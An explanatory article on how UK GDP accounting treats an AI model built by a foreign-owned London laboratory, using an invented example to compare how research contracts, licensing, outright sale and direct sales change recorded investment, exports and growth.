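The effect of an AI model on UK GDP depends on who owns it. National accounts assign an asset to its economic owner, the organisation that accepts the risks and is entitled to the benefits. This may not be the organisation that employs the researchers.

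In an invented example, a London laboratory with a foreign parent company spends £100 million in one year developing a model, with £60 million going on staff and £40 million on computing power rented from abroad. In the second year, foreign customers pay £500 million to use the model, and running it for them requires another £200 million of computing power from abroad. The table compares four possible contracts.

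| Contract | Who owns the model | Paid to the laboratory | Added to UK GDP, first year | Added to UK GDP, second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parent pays for the research at cost plus 10% | Parent | £110 million | £70 million | 0 |
| The laboratory licenses the model to the parent | Laboratory | £150 million | £60 million | £150 million |
| The laboratory sells the model to the parent in the second year | Laboratory, then parent | £400 million | £60 million | 0 |
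| The laboratory sells directly to customers | Laboratory | £500 million | £60 million | £300 million |

Under the first contract, the UK exports £110 million of research services and imports £40 million of computing power, leaving net exports of £70 million. The customers' £500 million goes to the parent and isn't counted in UK GDP, even though people in London did all the research.

Under the other contracts, the laboratory first creates an asset for itself. The accounts record £100 million of investment and subtract the £40 million of imports. Licensing the asset then adds £150 million of exports. Most of this is profit belonging to the parent, but it still counts towards UK GDP, which measures production in the country regardless of who owns the company. An outright sale adds nothing to GDP in the second year, because the £400 million of exports is offset by a £400 million fall in investment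 when the asset leaves the country.

The parent could also finance the laboratory by buying new shares in it. The ONS would record that money as foreign direct investment, which is not part of GDP. The laboratory might then have no turnover, and the ONS would need other data, such as research spending, to include its work in GDP.

When British customers pay the foreign parent, the effect on GDP also depends on the length of the licence. The ONS counts a software licence of more than a year as investment and one of a year or less as an everyday input. If a bank pays £12 million for a three-year licence, GDP does not change, as with imported servers. If it pays £4 million for a one-year licence, its gross value added falls by £4 million, unless the software helps it to produce more.

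A change in contract can therefore look like economic growth. If the parent doubled its licence payment from £150 million to £300 million a year, UK GDP would rise by £150 million a year without anyone in London doing more work. UK GDP is about £750 billion a quarter, so new licence payments of £1 billion in one quarter would add about 0.13 percentage points to growth, nearly as much as the computer programming industry added in the third quarter. Grant Fitzner mentioned the leasing of intellectual property as one source of growth that quarter, but did not connect it with AI or with payments from foreign parents.
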